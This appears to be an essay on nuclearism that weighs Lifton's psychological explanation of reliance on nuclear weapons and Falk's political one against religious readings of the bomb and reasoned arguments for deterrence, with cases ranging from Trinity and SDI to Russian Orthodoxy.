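In his half of *Indefensible Weapons*, Falk traced dependence on nuclear weapons to an older habit, which he called Machiavellian, of doing whatever victory required. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in a raid that, according to Buruma, killed more people than either atomic bomb. Having accepted this, the American government needed no new moral outlook to use the bomb.

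In a review of *Indefensible Weapons*, Sharp summarises Falk's account of what came next. American officials regarded their nuclear superiority as a tangible asset they could use to get their way abroad. They tried to preserve it after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the effort brought more secrecy at home.

Secrecy was one part of a broader loss of democratic control. Falk, in *Nuclear Weapons and the End of Democracy* (1982), argued that the weapons damage democracy simply by existing, because a leader or a few advisers can start a nuclear war without any effective democratic check. This is partly because a long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour, which is too little time for a legislature to debate a response. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch.

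Falk thought voters had little control over slower decisions either. In an essay reprinted in *On Nuclear Weapons* (Falk, 2019), he argued that bureaucracies controlled security policy, which prevented American voters from turning their wish for less nuclear risk into official policy. He added that most of the peace movement didn't understand this and so pursued solutions that could achieve very little.

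The early 1980s offer some support for this view. Most of the states that voted on a nuclear freeze in 1982 approved it, but the build-up continued. Two years later, however, President Reagan won forty-nine states despite opposing the freeze, so many of the freeze's supporters can't have treated it as the deciding issue. A later case supports Falk better. In *Biden's Foreign Policy and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), a dialogue between Falk and Krieger, Krieger recalls reports that President Obama wanted to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and met considerable resistance from his national security team.

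Officials could answer uneasy citizens by pointing to the Soviet Union and presenting the weapons as the lesser evil. Falk believed that officials deliberately exaggerated the Soviet threat. In one well-known exaggeration, American politicians warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. It is harder to show that the exaggeration was deliberate, because Soviet secrecy had left American analysts guessing and some had honestly guessed too high.

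Falk's explanation is also harder to apply to the Soviet Union, which had no democratic process to abandon but built an even larger arsenal. Himal Southasian cites the writer Robert Jungk, who found that secrecy, surveillance and police-state methods accompany the nuclear establishment in every country. If he was right, secrecy may be a result of having nuclear weapons as much as a cause of depending on them.

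Falk later described motives that apply more widely. In *Nuclear Complacency and the Dangerous Drift Toward a New Cold War*, Falk (2020) distinguished the reasons governments give for keeping the weapons from reasons they don't acknowledge. In public they cite deterrence and the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. In his view they also want status, leverage over other countries and more options in foreign policy. Even a calm government could want the bomb to avoid military intervention. Falk noted that states without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq and Libya, seem more likely to suffer intervention than states that have them, such as North Korea.

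Alliances can also keep a country dependent on the bomb. In the dialogue with Krieger, Falk said that American deterrence reassures allies such as Japan and South Korea, which might otherwise want nuclear weapons of their own. This creates what Falk called "a suicidal knot", in which an American president who wants to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has a reason to keep the American ones.

### Where the two accounts meet and part

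In 1956 the National Security Council and the Federal Civil Defense Administration set up a panel to judge whether Americans would support policies that risked nuclear war. Psychiatrists and other physicians took part. According to Lifton, who draws on the historian William Vandercook, the panel recommended calm discussion groups across the country, with fewer images of disaster. It warned that dwelling on annihilation would make people want to avoid nuclear war no matter what and weaken their support for policies that carried a substantial risk of it.

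Lifton used this episode to show professionals telling the public what it was normal to feel. It supports Falk's explanation equally well, because the officials already had a policy and wanted public feeling to fit it. But the officials showed little enthusiasm for the discussion groups, and the programme came to nothing. Public concern still fell after 1963, so people can evidently grow calm about nuclear weapons without a government campaign.

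The two accounts can reinforce each other. Secrecy deprives people of the facts they would need to picture a nuclear war, and people who can't picture one are less likely to demand a say in policy, which leaves officials freer to keep their secrets. In a 2022 piece in Public Seminar, Lifton said that authorities who don't want too much awareness of the dangers can encourage numbing. People's reverence for nuclear experts, which he considered a part of numbing, also makes it easier for a few specialists to decide for everyone. Lifton had an institutional explanation for the specialists too, writing in *The Nazi Doctors* that bureaucracy makes numbing and doubling possible among people who take part in mass killing.

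Lifton's and Falk's accounts differ on what came first. Lifton's explanation begins with the fear of extinction, but Falk dates the American attempt to keep a nuclear advantage to 1945, when no other country had the bomb and the United States had only a handful, far too few to threaten the species. Officials could value the weapon before they had much reason to fear it. Lifton might reply that one destroyed city was enough to suggest the end of everything, as it did to the survivors he interviewed. But the officials in Washington hadn't been in Hiroshima, and they may have wanted the bomb for its power rather than for relief from dread.

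Lifton and Falk also assumed very different things about the public. Lifton's explanation requires people to have some hidden terror and then some attachment to the weapons that relieves it. In Falk's, they can be uninformed, afraid of the Soviet Union or busy with other things, without feeling anything religious about the bomb. A study showing that most citizens felt no awe or devotion would therefore badly damage Lifton's account but not Falk's. One review of Lifton and Markusen's book, also titled *The genocidal mentality*, made a similar point about the professionals. The reviewer thought politics was probably their most important motive, citing the race to build an atomic bomb before Germany and the fear that the Soviet Union would develop a hydrogen bomb.

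Falk's account explains enthusiasm less well. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, crowds in both countries celebrated in the streets. Official secrecy can't explain why people with no part in the decision were pleased. Lifton's idea that fear of extinction attaches people to the bomb comes closer, although national pride would also explain the celebrations.

### The proposed remedies

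Lifton's remedy was for people to picture the weapons' effects, which he called "imagining the real", a phrase he took from the philosopher Martin Buber. The physicians' movement tried to help people do this by explaining why doctors could not help after a nuclear war. As Lifton recalled its message in 2024, doctors would like to patch people up as they do after any war, but there would be no medical facilities, and the doctors and their patients would be dead. He also valued survivors' testimony because they could describe the destruction in a way that others believed.

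In 1987, though, Lifton conceded that the most important part of the picture, the "nothingness" that people had to confront, defies the imagination. Unlike the nothingness that Buddhists and Christian mystics seek, he wrote, it serves no purpose, such as clearing the mind or uniting it with God. He hoped that the mind would rebel against trying to imagine it and that this rebellion would lead people to act, but it might also lead them to give up. One of the reasons Martin gave for belief in nuclear extinction was that exaggerating the danger can justify doing nothing.

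In the longer term, Lifton hoped people would develop a "species self", a sense of identity that includes all other human beings because they share the same fate. A person with a species self would still be an American or a Russian but would also feel bound to everyone else. At meetings of the international physicians' group, an American or Soviet delegate would propose a toast to the other side's health because "if you die we die".

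The group soon had to work out what such loyalty required. When it won the Nobel Peace Prize, there was an uproar over a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, which Yevgeny Chazov, the head of its Soviet branch, had signed years earlier. Lifton called the letter despicable, but he wanted the Americans to keep working with their Soviet colleagues on disarmament while continually pressing them about human rights. His idea of a species self didn't settle how to balance the two. He admitted that it implied no particular politics and would not, by itself, get rid of a single nuclear weapon.

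In 1990 Lifton and Markusen argued that humanity's survival depended on replacing the genocidal mentality with the species self. First Things called the concept "daffy" and complained that their book blamed strong opposition to it on fear, so any objection seemed to confirm the theory.

Falk didn't think fear-driven activism would be enough to overcome people's passivity. According to Connery, he wanted a "holistic world picture" that would treat humanity and the world as one. This is close to Lifton's species self, though Falk was concerned with how people understand politics rather than, like Lifton, how they understand themselves. Connery found Falk's idea rather vague but worth pursuing.

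Falk's short-term proposals were more definite. In 2021 he called for all the nuclear powers to promise jointly not to use nuclear weapons first, and to change their plans and deployments to match. If the others refused, he wanted the United States and Russia to do so themselves. He also suggested that countries without the weapons should threaten to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the nuclear powers didn't honour their duty to disarm within two years. Krieger pointed out that a government could break a promise not to strike first. He suggested storing warheads apart from their missiles, which would make a first strike much harder.

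## In what sense the bomb became an object of religious faith

When Lifton called nuclearism a secular religion, he was defining religion by what a belief does for the people who hold it. On this functional definition, whatever gives people ultimate meaning, safety and some victory over death is their religion, even if it has no god. The other common kind of definition, called substantive, concerns what people believe in. A famous example is the anthropologist Edward Tylor's 1871 definition of religion, at its minimum, as belief in spiritual beings.

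By Tylor's definition nuclearism isn't a religion, because hardly anyone thinks a warhead is a spirit. Lifton's claim depends on the functional definition, because it concerns what believers hope to get from the bomb. In *The Broken Connection*, he writes that they want relief from the fear of death and also want to restore "a lost sense of immortality", in a passage quoted by the American theologian G. Clarke Chapman (Chapman (1990), in *Nuclear Absolutism and the Quest for Certainty*). *核兵器─偽りの希望と真実の黙示録* ("Nuclear Weapons: False Hope and True Apocalypse"), a Japanese essay on Chapman's work by マーチー (David Murchie), quotes more of the passage, in which Lifton adds that the believer credits this technological deity with unlimited powers of creation as well as destruction, and may rely on the weapons to keep the world going.

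A functional definition covers almost anything, though. People look to money, nations and medicine for safety or lasting meaning, but a patient who trusts a surgeon with her life isn't practicing a religion. The political scientist Reid Pauly similarly suggested that people put comparable faith in the free market and in the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He was writing in *Roundtable 15-53 on Hymans, "The Bomb as God"* (Walker, Evangelista and colleagues, 2024), a discussion of an article by Jacques Hymans about religious metaphors for the bomb.

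The best defense of Lifton is to narrow the definition of religious faith by adding two conditions about conduct. People must keep their confidence when the evidence goes against it, and they must treat doubt as disloyal or forbidden, not merely mistaken. Confidence in surgery then doesn't count, because surgeons abandon operations that fail in trials. Some people's belief in free markets might still count, but a defender of Lifton can accept that because the narrower definition concerns how people hold a belief, not its subject. Under this definition, people can have religious faith in the bomb even if they discuss it in technical terms, and calling it a god is not enough.

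### The language of Trinity

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built it, had named the test Trinity and later said he had been thinking of John Donne's religious poems. William Laurence, a New York Times reporter who watched the explosion, wrote that time stood still and that he felt privileged to see the birth of the world. Murchie notes that he also compared it to witnessing the Second Coming of Christ. But the Army had recruited Laurence to write its announcements about the bomb, so his job was to make the bomb sound momentous.

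General Farrell, who admired the beauty of the light, also wrote that the roar made the watchers feel blasphemous for tampering with forces reserved to the Almighty. Here he describes the bomb as a trespass against God, not a replacement for him.

The most famous religious reference to the explosion comes from Oppenheimer, who said in a 1965 television programme that it had reminded him of a line from the Hindu scripture the Bhagavad Gita, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." In the poem, a god says this while urging a reluctant prince to fight. Oppenheimer may have been comparing the bomb to the god, or himself to the prince who does his duty. But he was speaking twenty years after the test, and his brother Frank, who was there with him, remembered only that they had said it worked.

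Lifton found more significance in a hope that Oppenheimer shared with the physicist Niels Bohr. In an interview that Mitchell (2023) excerpts in *Robert Jay Lifton On Nuclearism and Oppenheimerism*, Lifton recalls their idea that the weapon could do good as well as cause havoc, because using it would prevent all future wars. Sivak argues in *Destroyer of Worlds* that the whole purpose of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was to end war in general, and that its scientists and politicians expected the explosion to be a kind of revelation.

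This hope sounds like a hope of salvation, but it could also come from ordinary reasoning about deterrence. Oppenheimer's later actions are better evidence. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lifton thought Oppenheimer never quite gave up the original hope, but credited him with becoming the most outspoken critic of nuclearism where hydrogen bombs were concerned. Oppenheimer used religious language and had some faith in the bomb, but he was willing to say that a bigger one would make things worse.

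Edward Teller used much less religious language but came closer to devotion. He pressed for the hydrogen bomb throughout the 1940s and opposed the 1963 test-ban treaty. He also proposed digging a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions, and in the 1980s he promoted a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, to shoot down missiles. This is the belief in the bomb's power to create as well as destroy that Lifton described in 1979. Teller had grown up in Hungary and feared the Soviet Union, which can explain his support for the hydrogen bomb and for testing, but not the harbour. An inventor's enthusiasm might explain that, and nothing in this record shows that he was looking for relief from the fear of death. He was clearly attached to nuclear weapons and may have been devoted to them.

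People can also feel religious awe at the bomb without trusting it. In a 1968 review of *Death in Life* in The New York Review of Books, the writer Paul Goodman argued that the Hiroshima survivors had been through a religious experience. They spoke of having seen hell, felt they belonged to a fellowship with a mission, and thought that ordinary speech might profane what had happened. Many joined the peace movement. Goodman believed that modern people had put their faith in science, which had seemed to prove itself by its results, and that the bomb had made science frightening.

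Governments may have practical reasons for using sacred language. North Korea has called its arsenal an "Almighty Sword". Pauly suggests that a new nuclear power might talk this way as a bargaining move, because a leader who has taught the public to revere a weapon will find it harder to trade away, and foreign negotiators know this. James Lebovic, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks that most speakers mean only that the bomb is "God-like" in its destructiveness. Church Life Journal's *Nuclear Peace as the Mock Version of the Gospel* says that people used to call the bomb "our new sacrament", but very few meant it as more than a vague metaphor. Most of the sacred language used about the bomb since 1945 is probably rhetoric of this sort.

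### Total protection: Star Wars and Golden Dome

Lifton made his most explicit charge of idolatry against the Strategic Defense Initiative. The programme was to use several layers of weapons, some in space, to destroy Soviet missiles shortly after launch, in mid-course and near their targets. In his 1987 essay, Lifton called it a "cosmology" that concerned theologians as much as political theorists. He used dictionary definitions of idolatry, which cover both the worship of false gods and "immoderate attachment" to a thing. In his view, Americans were asking technology to do what people should do for themselves, and were becoming bystanders in a contest between machines that destroy and machines that protect.

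He conceded that the system might stop some missiles, but he thought total protection was an illusion, and the arithmetic supports this view. If an enemy launched 1,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would let through 100, and one that stopped 99 per cent would let through ten, which could still destroy ten cities. Firing two interceptors at each warhead would raise a 90 per cent success rate to 99 per cent only if the interceptors failed independently, and a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the other.

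Reagan's commitment to missile defence was not faith in the bomb. He wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, and at a summit in Reykjavik in 1986 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing to eliminate them. The talks failed when Gorbachev insisted on confining missile-defence tests to the laboratory and Reagan refused, giving up a chance to abolish existing weapons in order to protect a defence that did not exist yet. He may have had faith in American technology, or he may have wanted insurance in case the Soviet Union cheated. Lifton noticed that supporters of the missile-defence programme had started calling it immoral to threaten millions of people, and he described this as a half-conversion to the peace movement's view.

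The government also lowered its ambitions in response to evidence. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. By 1991 the government aimed only to stop a small or accidental attack, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed the programme in its original form. Some supporters may still have believed in a perfect shield, but the programme as an institution fails the first condition for religious faith, confidence that survives contrary evidence.

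President Trump revived the promise in January 2025, when he ordered the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome. That May he said it would finish what Reagan had started and end the missile threat to the American homeland forever. He said it would take roughly three years, cost about $175 billion and have a success rate very close to 100 per cent. The Congressional Budget Office had just estimated that enough space-based interceptors to stop one or two North Korean missiles could alone cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years.

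Lifton's phrase "grand illusion" fits this promise well, but the rest of his reading fits less well. He described Star Wars as a moral crusade against the "nuclear demon", whereas Trump's order also undertook to guarantee the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Golden Dome would add a shield to the arsenal and was never supposed to make it obsolete. Lifton's warning about the arms race may apply better, since Russia and China jointly called the plan destabilising in May 2025. A president's sales pitch is evidence of rhetoric, but showing idolatry would require finding supporters whose confidence didn't change when interceptors missed.

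### Saints and warheads in Russia

In Russia the connection between religion and nuclear weapons is literal. Dmitry Adamsky, an Israeli scholar of military strategy, traced it in *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy* (2019), which several specialists discuss in a roundtable introduced by Jon Askonas (Askonas, in *Book Review Roundtable*). The connection began in Sarov, a monastery town associated with Saint Seraphim, a hermit whom the Russian Orthodox Church canonised in 1903. After the Second World War the Soviet government put its first nuclear weapons design bureau on the site of the monastery and closed the town to outsiders.

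In December 1990 the Church found Seraphim's relics in storage in a Leningrad cathedral. The following August, Patriarch Aleksii visited the closed town while arranging the relics' return to the area. The weapons designers were nervous about meeting him, but they got on well. Both needed help, because the Church was recovering from decades of persecution and the designers were losing their funding and public respect as the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1996 the patriarch hosted a conference on nuclear weapons and national security, and senior figures in the industry later credited it with helping them survive.

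Religion then spread through Russia's nuclear forces. Land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each acquired a patron saint. Priests served at nuclear bases and went to sea with submarine crews, and icons appeared on nuclear platforms. Some of this began with officers and men in isolated, stressful jobs who wanted pastoral care, and President Putin's government took up the relationship only in its second decade. Adamsky summarises the outlook as the belief that Russia must be a strong nuclear power to stay Orthodox, and must be Orthodox to stay a strong nuclear power.

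This is religion by Tylor's definition, but the object of worship is God. The bomb, which the Church blessed, is an instrument that God has provided, and Seraphim is a saint who protects the people who make it. Yegor Kholmogorov, a nationalist writer who promoted the idea, said that nuclear weapons would defend Russia from the forces of Satan until the Second Coming, but even he did not treat them as divine.

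The Russian case also suggests a problem for Lifton's explanation. According to Murchie, Lifton believed that the older ways of feeling immortal had weakened, leaving a vacuum for new ideologies such as nuclearism to fill. Sarov's designers had about as much reason as anyone to turn to nuclearism. They had built the bomb, and when communism collapsed they lost the ideology that had given their work its purpose. Many of them turned to a thousand-year-old church instead, so the bomb evidently did not give them enough meaning on its own.

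Nobody knows how much the Church influences nuclear decisions. Olga Oliker, one of the reviewers, thinks Adamsky shows its presence in the nuclear forces but largely assumes its influence. She asks whether the Church is more active there than in other parts of the army or in schools, and points out that many Russians profess a faith but don't go to church. Adamsky found no systematic theology of nuclear strategy. Anya Fink, another reviewer, describes the Sarov bureau's plan to buy seventy-six rhinestone-covered icons. The state nuclear corporation defended the plan by saying that icons were better souvenirs than vodka. Fink also notes that more than ninety leading academics objected when a nuclear engineering institute in Moscow opened a theology department in 2012.

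Religious belief could still affect deterrence. In 2018 Putin said that if an aggressor attacked Russia, Russians would go to heaven as martyrs while the aggressors would be wiped out. In the comparison *p* × *C* > *G*, a leader who really expected heaven would put a lower value on *C*, the damage his country would suffer, and so would be harder to deter. Oliker doubts that Putin or his soldiers are sure enough of the afterlife to want to test it. Putin's remark was also a threat of retaliation, and a threat is more useful if the other side thinks the speaker isn't afraid to die.

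### American churches and the end of the world

American Christians disagree about the bomb. Providence (2016) reports that the number of churches opposing American nuclear policy has grown considerably over several decades, and that more liberal ones, such as the Methodists and Episcopalians, oppose having the weapons even as a deterrent. The papacy has also come to support abolition. In the 1980s Lifton worried about Protestant fundamentalists who believed the Bible foretold a final war.

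Lifton's example came from A. G. Mojtabai's study of Amarillo, Texas, near the plant where the United States assembles its warheads. Some fundamentalists there regarded nuclear war "simply as implementation of God's own design for creation". Lifton thought they imagined themselves surviving to enter a new heaven and a new earth, and so winning the final victory over death.

This is the closest match to the part of his definition that concerns immortality, but it doesn't show faith in the bomb. These believers expected Christ to save them and didn't need the weapons for security. Soviet warheads would have fulfilled the prophecy as well as American ones. Their faith may have made them less afraid of nuclear war and less willing to work against it, which is a serious danger but different from faith in the bomb. The theologian Gordon Kaufman, whom Chapman discusses, saw the same fatalism in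 Christians who think prophecy makes nuclear war inevitable and in those who think God would never allow it.

Belief in the end times didn't always make people passive. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Armageddon* (2010), Reagan believed deeply in a coming Armageddon and was ready to take exceptional measures to avoid it. Lifton suspected that prophecy gave Reagan a psychological "backup", because if his efforts for peace failed, the war could still be part of God's plan. That is possible, but Lifton offered no evidence that this belief changed any of Reagan's decisions. Lebovic observes that Reagan called for large, verifiable cuts on both sides in a 1982 radio address on nuclear weapons, which he ended by asking God's blessing.

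### Chernus, Chapman and Ungar

Lifton wrote that people needed new myths to grasp their relationship to the bomb, since the genie and Pandora's box were inadequate. The historian of religion Ira Chernus thought people already had too many nuclear myths. In his 1984 address *Mythology and Nuclear Strategy*, he argued that psychic numbing explains why people avoid thinking about nuclear war, but that when they do think about it, they turn it into myth.

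Chernus found an old story behind each American nuclear strategy. In plans for winning a nuclear war, a hero kills a monster with a magic weapon. In deterrence, the weapon becomes a magic wall behind which people can live in peace. In the third story, which is about omnipotence, the United States keeps the monster in its lair by threatening it and is free to run the rest of the world. In all three, a superhuman power helps bring a permanent victory over chaos, and Chernus suggested that this was why the public cared so little about the differences between the strategies.

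Chernus thought that myth and numbing reinforce each other. Modern people accept only literal truth, so they take the myths for plain descriptions of the Soviet Union and its missiles. The myths are too shallow to make anyone feel what a nuclear war would be like, but satisfying enough to stop people looking further. In *Nuclear Madness*, he traced the problem to the start of the modern age, when the West gained mastery over nature and lost much of its religious imagination. His remedy was a better myth, in which the weapons are the monster and Americans and Russians fight it together.

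Part of Chernus's account can be tested. Deterrence cannot stop missiles once an enemy has launched them, so anyone who pictures it as a wall is making a factual mistake that a survey could detect. Several American polls in the 1990s, some commissioned by advocates of missile defence, found that most respondents thought their country could already shoot down a long-range missile, although it had no such defence. That fits Chernus's account, but people who simply knew little about missile defence could have given the same answers. His mythic patterns are also very flexible. The story of a hero, a monster and a wall could describe most wars and many vaccination campaigns, and his own proposal follows the same plot.

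Chapman argued in *Facing the Nuclear Heresy* (1986), and again in 1990, that churches should condemn nuclearism as a heresy. In the later piece he drew on the English theologian Oliver O'Donovan, who argued that deterrence uses an absolute threat to protect something relative, the survival of Western society. O'Donovan thought deterrence came from the same longing as utopian pacifism, a wish to escape the compromises of ordinary history. He was not a pacifist, and wanted to renounce nuclear attacks on cities while improving the means of fighting limited wars.

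Chapman's precedents were the Barmen Declaration of 1934, in which German Protestants rejected Nazi claims over the church, and later declarations by world church bodies that apartheid was heretical. Few churches condemned the bomb in such strong terms. The Netherlands Reformed Church denounced deterrence as idolatry in 1979, but similar proposals failed in West Germany in 1958 and 1982 and in the Lutheran Church in America. Chapman admitted that words like "heresy" invite self-righteousness.

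Lifton, a psychiatrist, and O'Donovan, a theologian, both found a hidden religion in nuclear policy. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both were looking for whatever people treat as ultimate. A charge of heresy is also about whom people ought to trust. A Christian may think that relying on a threat to kill millions takes trust away from God, even if the officials who make the threat feel no reverence for the weapons. That is a reason for a church to oppose deterrence, but a historian can't infer from it what the officials believed.

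In *The Rise and Fall of Nuclearism* (1992), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar described American faith in the bomb as alternating with fear. Americans came out of the Second World War thinking of the bomb as an almost sacred guarantee of their country's power. Soviet successes then shook that faith, above all the first Soviet bomb in 1949 and the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Each shock caused a panic, and the people who temporarily lost faith in the bomb were the keenest to build more. The government responded with more and newer weapons, which restored confidence until the next shock.

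Ungar's theory is more definite than Lifton's because it predicts when governments will build more weapons. But a government with no faith in the bomb would also build more if its enemy did, so the best tests are cases in which the threat turned out to be small. In one such case, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellite photographs had disproved the supposed missile gap. Ungar's theory can explain that, but so can politics, since by some accounts the defence secretary thought 1,000 was the lowest number Congress would accept. Fear also didn't always restore faith in the bomb, since in the early 1980s it produced both a build-up and the largest antinuclear movement in American history.

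### The option governments don't examine

In "The Bomb as God" (2023), Hymans argued that nuclear states keep their weapons without ever seriously working out whether they should, and he saw religious faith in that failure. He attributed it to a metaphor so deep in their political culture that officials seldom notice it: they think of the bomb as a god, and so don't calculate whether to give it up.

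His best evidence came from three men who came to favour disarmament after long service and whose former colleagues then shunned them: George Lee Butler, who had commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles; Robert Green, a British naval officer; and Paul Quilès, a French defence minister. Quilès said that French nuclear doctrine was a religion one had no right to discuss. Their accounts directly concern the second condition for religious faith, that people treat doubt as forbidden. But three men are a small and unusual sample, and people who leave a group often describe it harshly. In Walker and colleagues' roundtable, Pauly offers Paul Nitze as a counterexample. Nitze, a famously hawkish American official, wrote late in life that he saw no compelling reason not to give up nuclear weapons unilaterally, and as far as Pauly knows, nobody shunned him for it.

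The armed forces remove doubters, much as a church might expel a sceptic. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took Major Harold Hering off missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. But the Air Force also had a military reason to remove him, since a deterrent is less credible if the crews might refuse to fire.

Governments have sometimes considered giving up the bomb. Hymans's examples include Reagan and the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which he counts whatever its sponsors' motives, because it set out concretely how the world could do without nuclear weapons. South Africa is a stronger case because it dismantled the six bombs it had secretly built, around 1990, as white rule and the wars on its borders were ending. No public cult could have grown up around secret bombs, so the case fits Hymans's theory,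 but it fits equally well with the view that governments keep nuclear weapons while they feel threatened and give them up when they don't.

Lebovic thinks leaders resist disarmament because they believe deterrence works and fear that a rival would cheat. Hymans replied by citing Lebovic's book, which argues that American strategists have long pursued a nuclear superiority they can't achieve. If strategists can take one unrealistic policy seriously, he asked, why not study disarmament? Lebovic had already offered an answer that doesn't involve religious faith: people tend to judge their security by what they already have, so giving up any weapon feels like a loss.

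## The objection that trust in deterrence is reasoned

If leaders keep nuclear weapons because deterrence works, a theory about their fear of death or their hidden religion has little left to explain. This is the most serious objection to Lifton and Falk, and it doesn't require anyone to like the bomb. It has four premises:

1. The country has a real adversary that might attack it or its allies.
2. Nuclear retaliation would cost that adversary more than it could hope to gain.
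3. The great powers haven't fought each other since 1945, and nuclear weapons are a large part of the reason.
4. Nobody has found a safer alternative.

A leader who believes all four premises will keep the weapons even if he hates them. His reliance on them is reasoned if he has good evidence for the premises and is willing to change his mind if that evidence gets worse, even if the premises are false.

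### The adversary

Patrick Glynn reviewed *Indefensible Weapons* together with a book of antinuclear essays by the British historian E. P. Thompson in *Anti-nuclear fantasies*, published in the American magazine Commentary in January 1983. He argued that both books rejected Western policy more than the weapons. He thought the authors blamed the United States and excused the Soviet Union because they felt alienated from American politics. He also complained that they distrusted all political arrangements and had no clear idea what should replace the existing ones. He accepted that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but pointed out that politics had so far prevented anyone from using them.

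Connery too found "a gross underestimation of the Soviet threat" in Lifton and Falk's book. He added that Falk's figure of ten or so warheads left little room for "destabilizing factors". Cheating is one example. If two countries agree to keep ten warheads each and one secretly keeps thirty, the country that cheats might hope to destroy the other's ten and still have some left. Twenty hidden warheads would hardly matter if both countries had thousands.

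Lifton and Falk could reply that they were writing for Americans, who could vote out their own government but not the Soviet one. That is a fair defence of their work as a political appeal, but a weaker one of it as an explanation. If Americans relied on the bomb partly out of fear of the Soviet army, an account that plays down that army will attribute too much of their reliance to psychology.

The sociologist Jeffrey Herf (1983) argued against Thompson that real political conflicts drove the arms race. The Soviet Union had built up its forces in Europe while NATO did nothing comparable, and the suppression of Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement, showed that it meant to keep control of its allies. But a government that holds on to Poland by force doesn't necessarily plan to invade West Germany. The American writer Ward Wilson, in *The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), found little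 evidence that either superpower was ever on the brink of attacking the other, and no evidence that either had decided to attack and then called it off because of the nuclear threat.

The first premise survives in a weaker form. Western governments knew the Soviet Union was hostile and heavily armed, but they couldn't be sure what its leaders intended, so it was reasonable to guard against an attack that might never have come. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strengthened the premise for Russia's neighbours. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and had no nuclear ally, whereas Russia has not invaded any member of NATO. But deterrence also protected Russia, the country that started the war, because fear of nuclear war was one reason NATO countries did not send troops to defend Ukraine.

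### The costs of attacking

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument for the second premise. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he distinguished deterrence from defence, which means making an attack hard to carry out. A country that relies on deterrence may be unable to stop an attack and can only threaten to punish it.

Waltz thought this threat made leaders careful even if they were not especially wise. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" he asked. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia. With little information, vague plans and people eager to fight, they blundered into the Crimean War. In 1962, by contrast, nuclear weapons made Kennedy and Khrushchev extremely cautious over Cuba.

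Waltz also thought deterrence could be fairly cheap. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), he called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that offered security at reasonable cost. A new battleship could make older ones obsolete because battleships fought each other, but missiles aimed at cities don't have to fight the enemy's missiles. A country with enough of them can therefore ignore many of its rival's improvements, so Waltz's defence of the bomb is also an argument against most of the arms race.

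Wilson attacked the premise by looking for cases in which destroying cities made a country give in, and he found almost none. Germany fought on for two years after the Allies destroyed Hamburg. Genghis Khan wiped out several cities in Central Asia in 1220, and other cities were still resisting him three years later. On Hiroshima, the apparent exception, Wilson cited historians who now think that Japan surrendered mainly because the Soviet Union entered the war. He reasoned that if leaders will put up with losing their cities, a threat to destroy those cities shouldn't deter them.

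*Nuclear Myth-Busting* (2009), a reply in the same journal, granted most of this history but said that Wilson had asked the wrong question. *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"* (Culp, 2012) argued that he had treated a decision to surrender as equivalent to a decision not to attack. A government deciding whether to surrender has already lost people and cities and has usually staked its survival on the war, while one deciding whether to attack still has everything to lose. Japan's leaders kept fighting after American bombers had burned dozens of their cities, but it doesn't follow that they would have attacked Pearl Harbor if they had expected to lose Tokyo the next day. Culp also noted that the ruler whose cities Genghis Khan attacked had fled at once and cared little for the people in them.

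Culp and the earlier reply are right about this, but Wilson had better evidence. Israel's nuclear weapons did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking it in 1973, and Britain's did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982. More recently, Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian territory. Ukrainian troops invaded the Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged several of the bombers that carry those weapons.

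The comparison *p* × *C* > *G* can explain these attacks. Argentina's generals knew that Britain could destroy Buenos Aires, so *C* was enormous, but they had good reason to think it would never do so over some thinly populated islands. With *p* close to zero, even a modest *G* outweighed *p* × *C*. Egypt and Syria had limited aims in 1973, chiefly to recover land Israel had taken in 1967. These cases refute the claim that nuclear weapons protect a country from every kind of attack, but they provide little evidence about whether the weapons would stop an attempt to conquer or destroy it.

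In Arms Control Wonk (2013), Wilson asked what would happen if nuclear deterrence, like ordinary deterrence, failed thirty or forty per cent of the time. That rate is plausible if the Falklands count as a failure. But if deterrence had failed that often in crises between nuclear-armed states over their survival, there would probably have been a nuclear war by now. Wilson has since become less sceptical. In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, he accepts that deterrence works much of the time but argues that this isn't good enough when a failure could kill 300 million people. He calls society's trust in deterrence "a troubled, anguished faith", which describes people who rely on the weapons without worshipping them surprisingly well.

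### Peace among the great powers

*Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, 2023) collects essays by current and former officials from the United States, Britain and France. In one, Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, points out that the two world wars killed nearly 100 million people and that wars between advanced countries then almost stopped. He grants that wealth, liberal values and exhaustion may have helped, but notes that people had been rich, civilised and exhausted before without giving up war. It also takes only one aggressive government to start a war, and he doubts that every government has become peaceful. He thinks it more plausible that the bomb has frightened even the aggressive ones.

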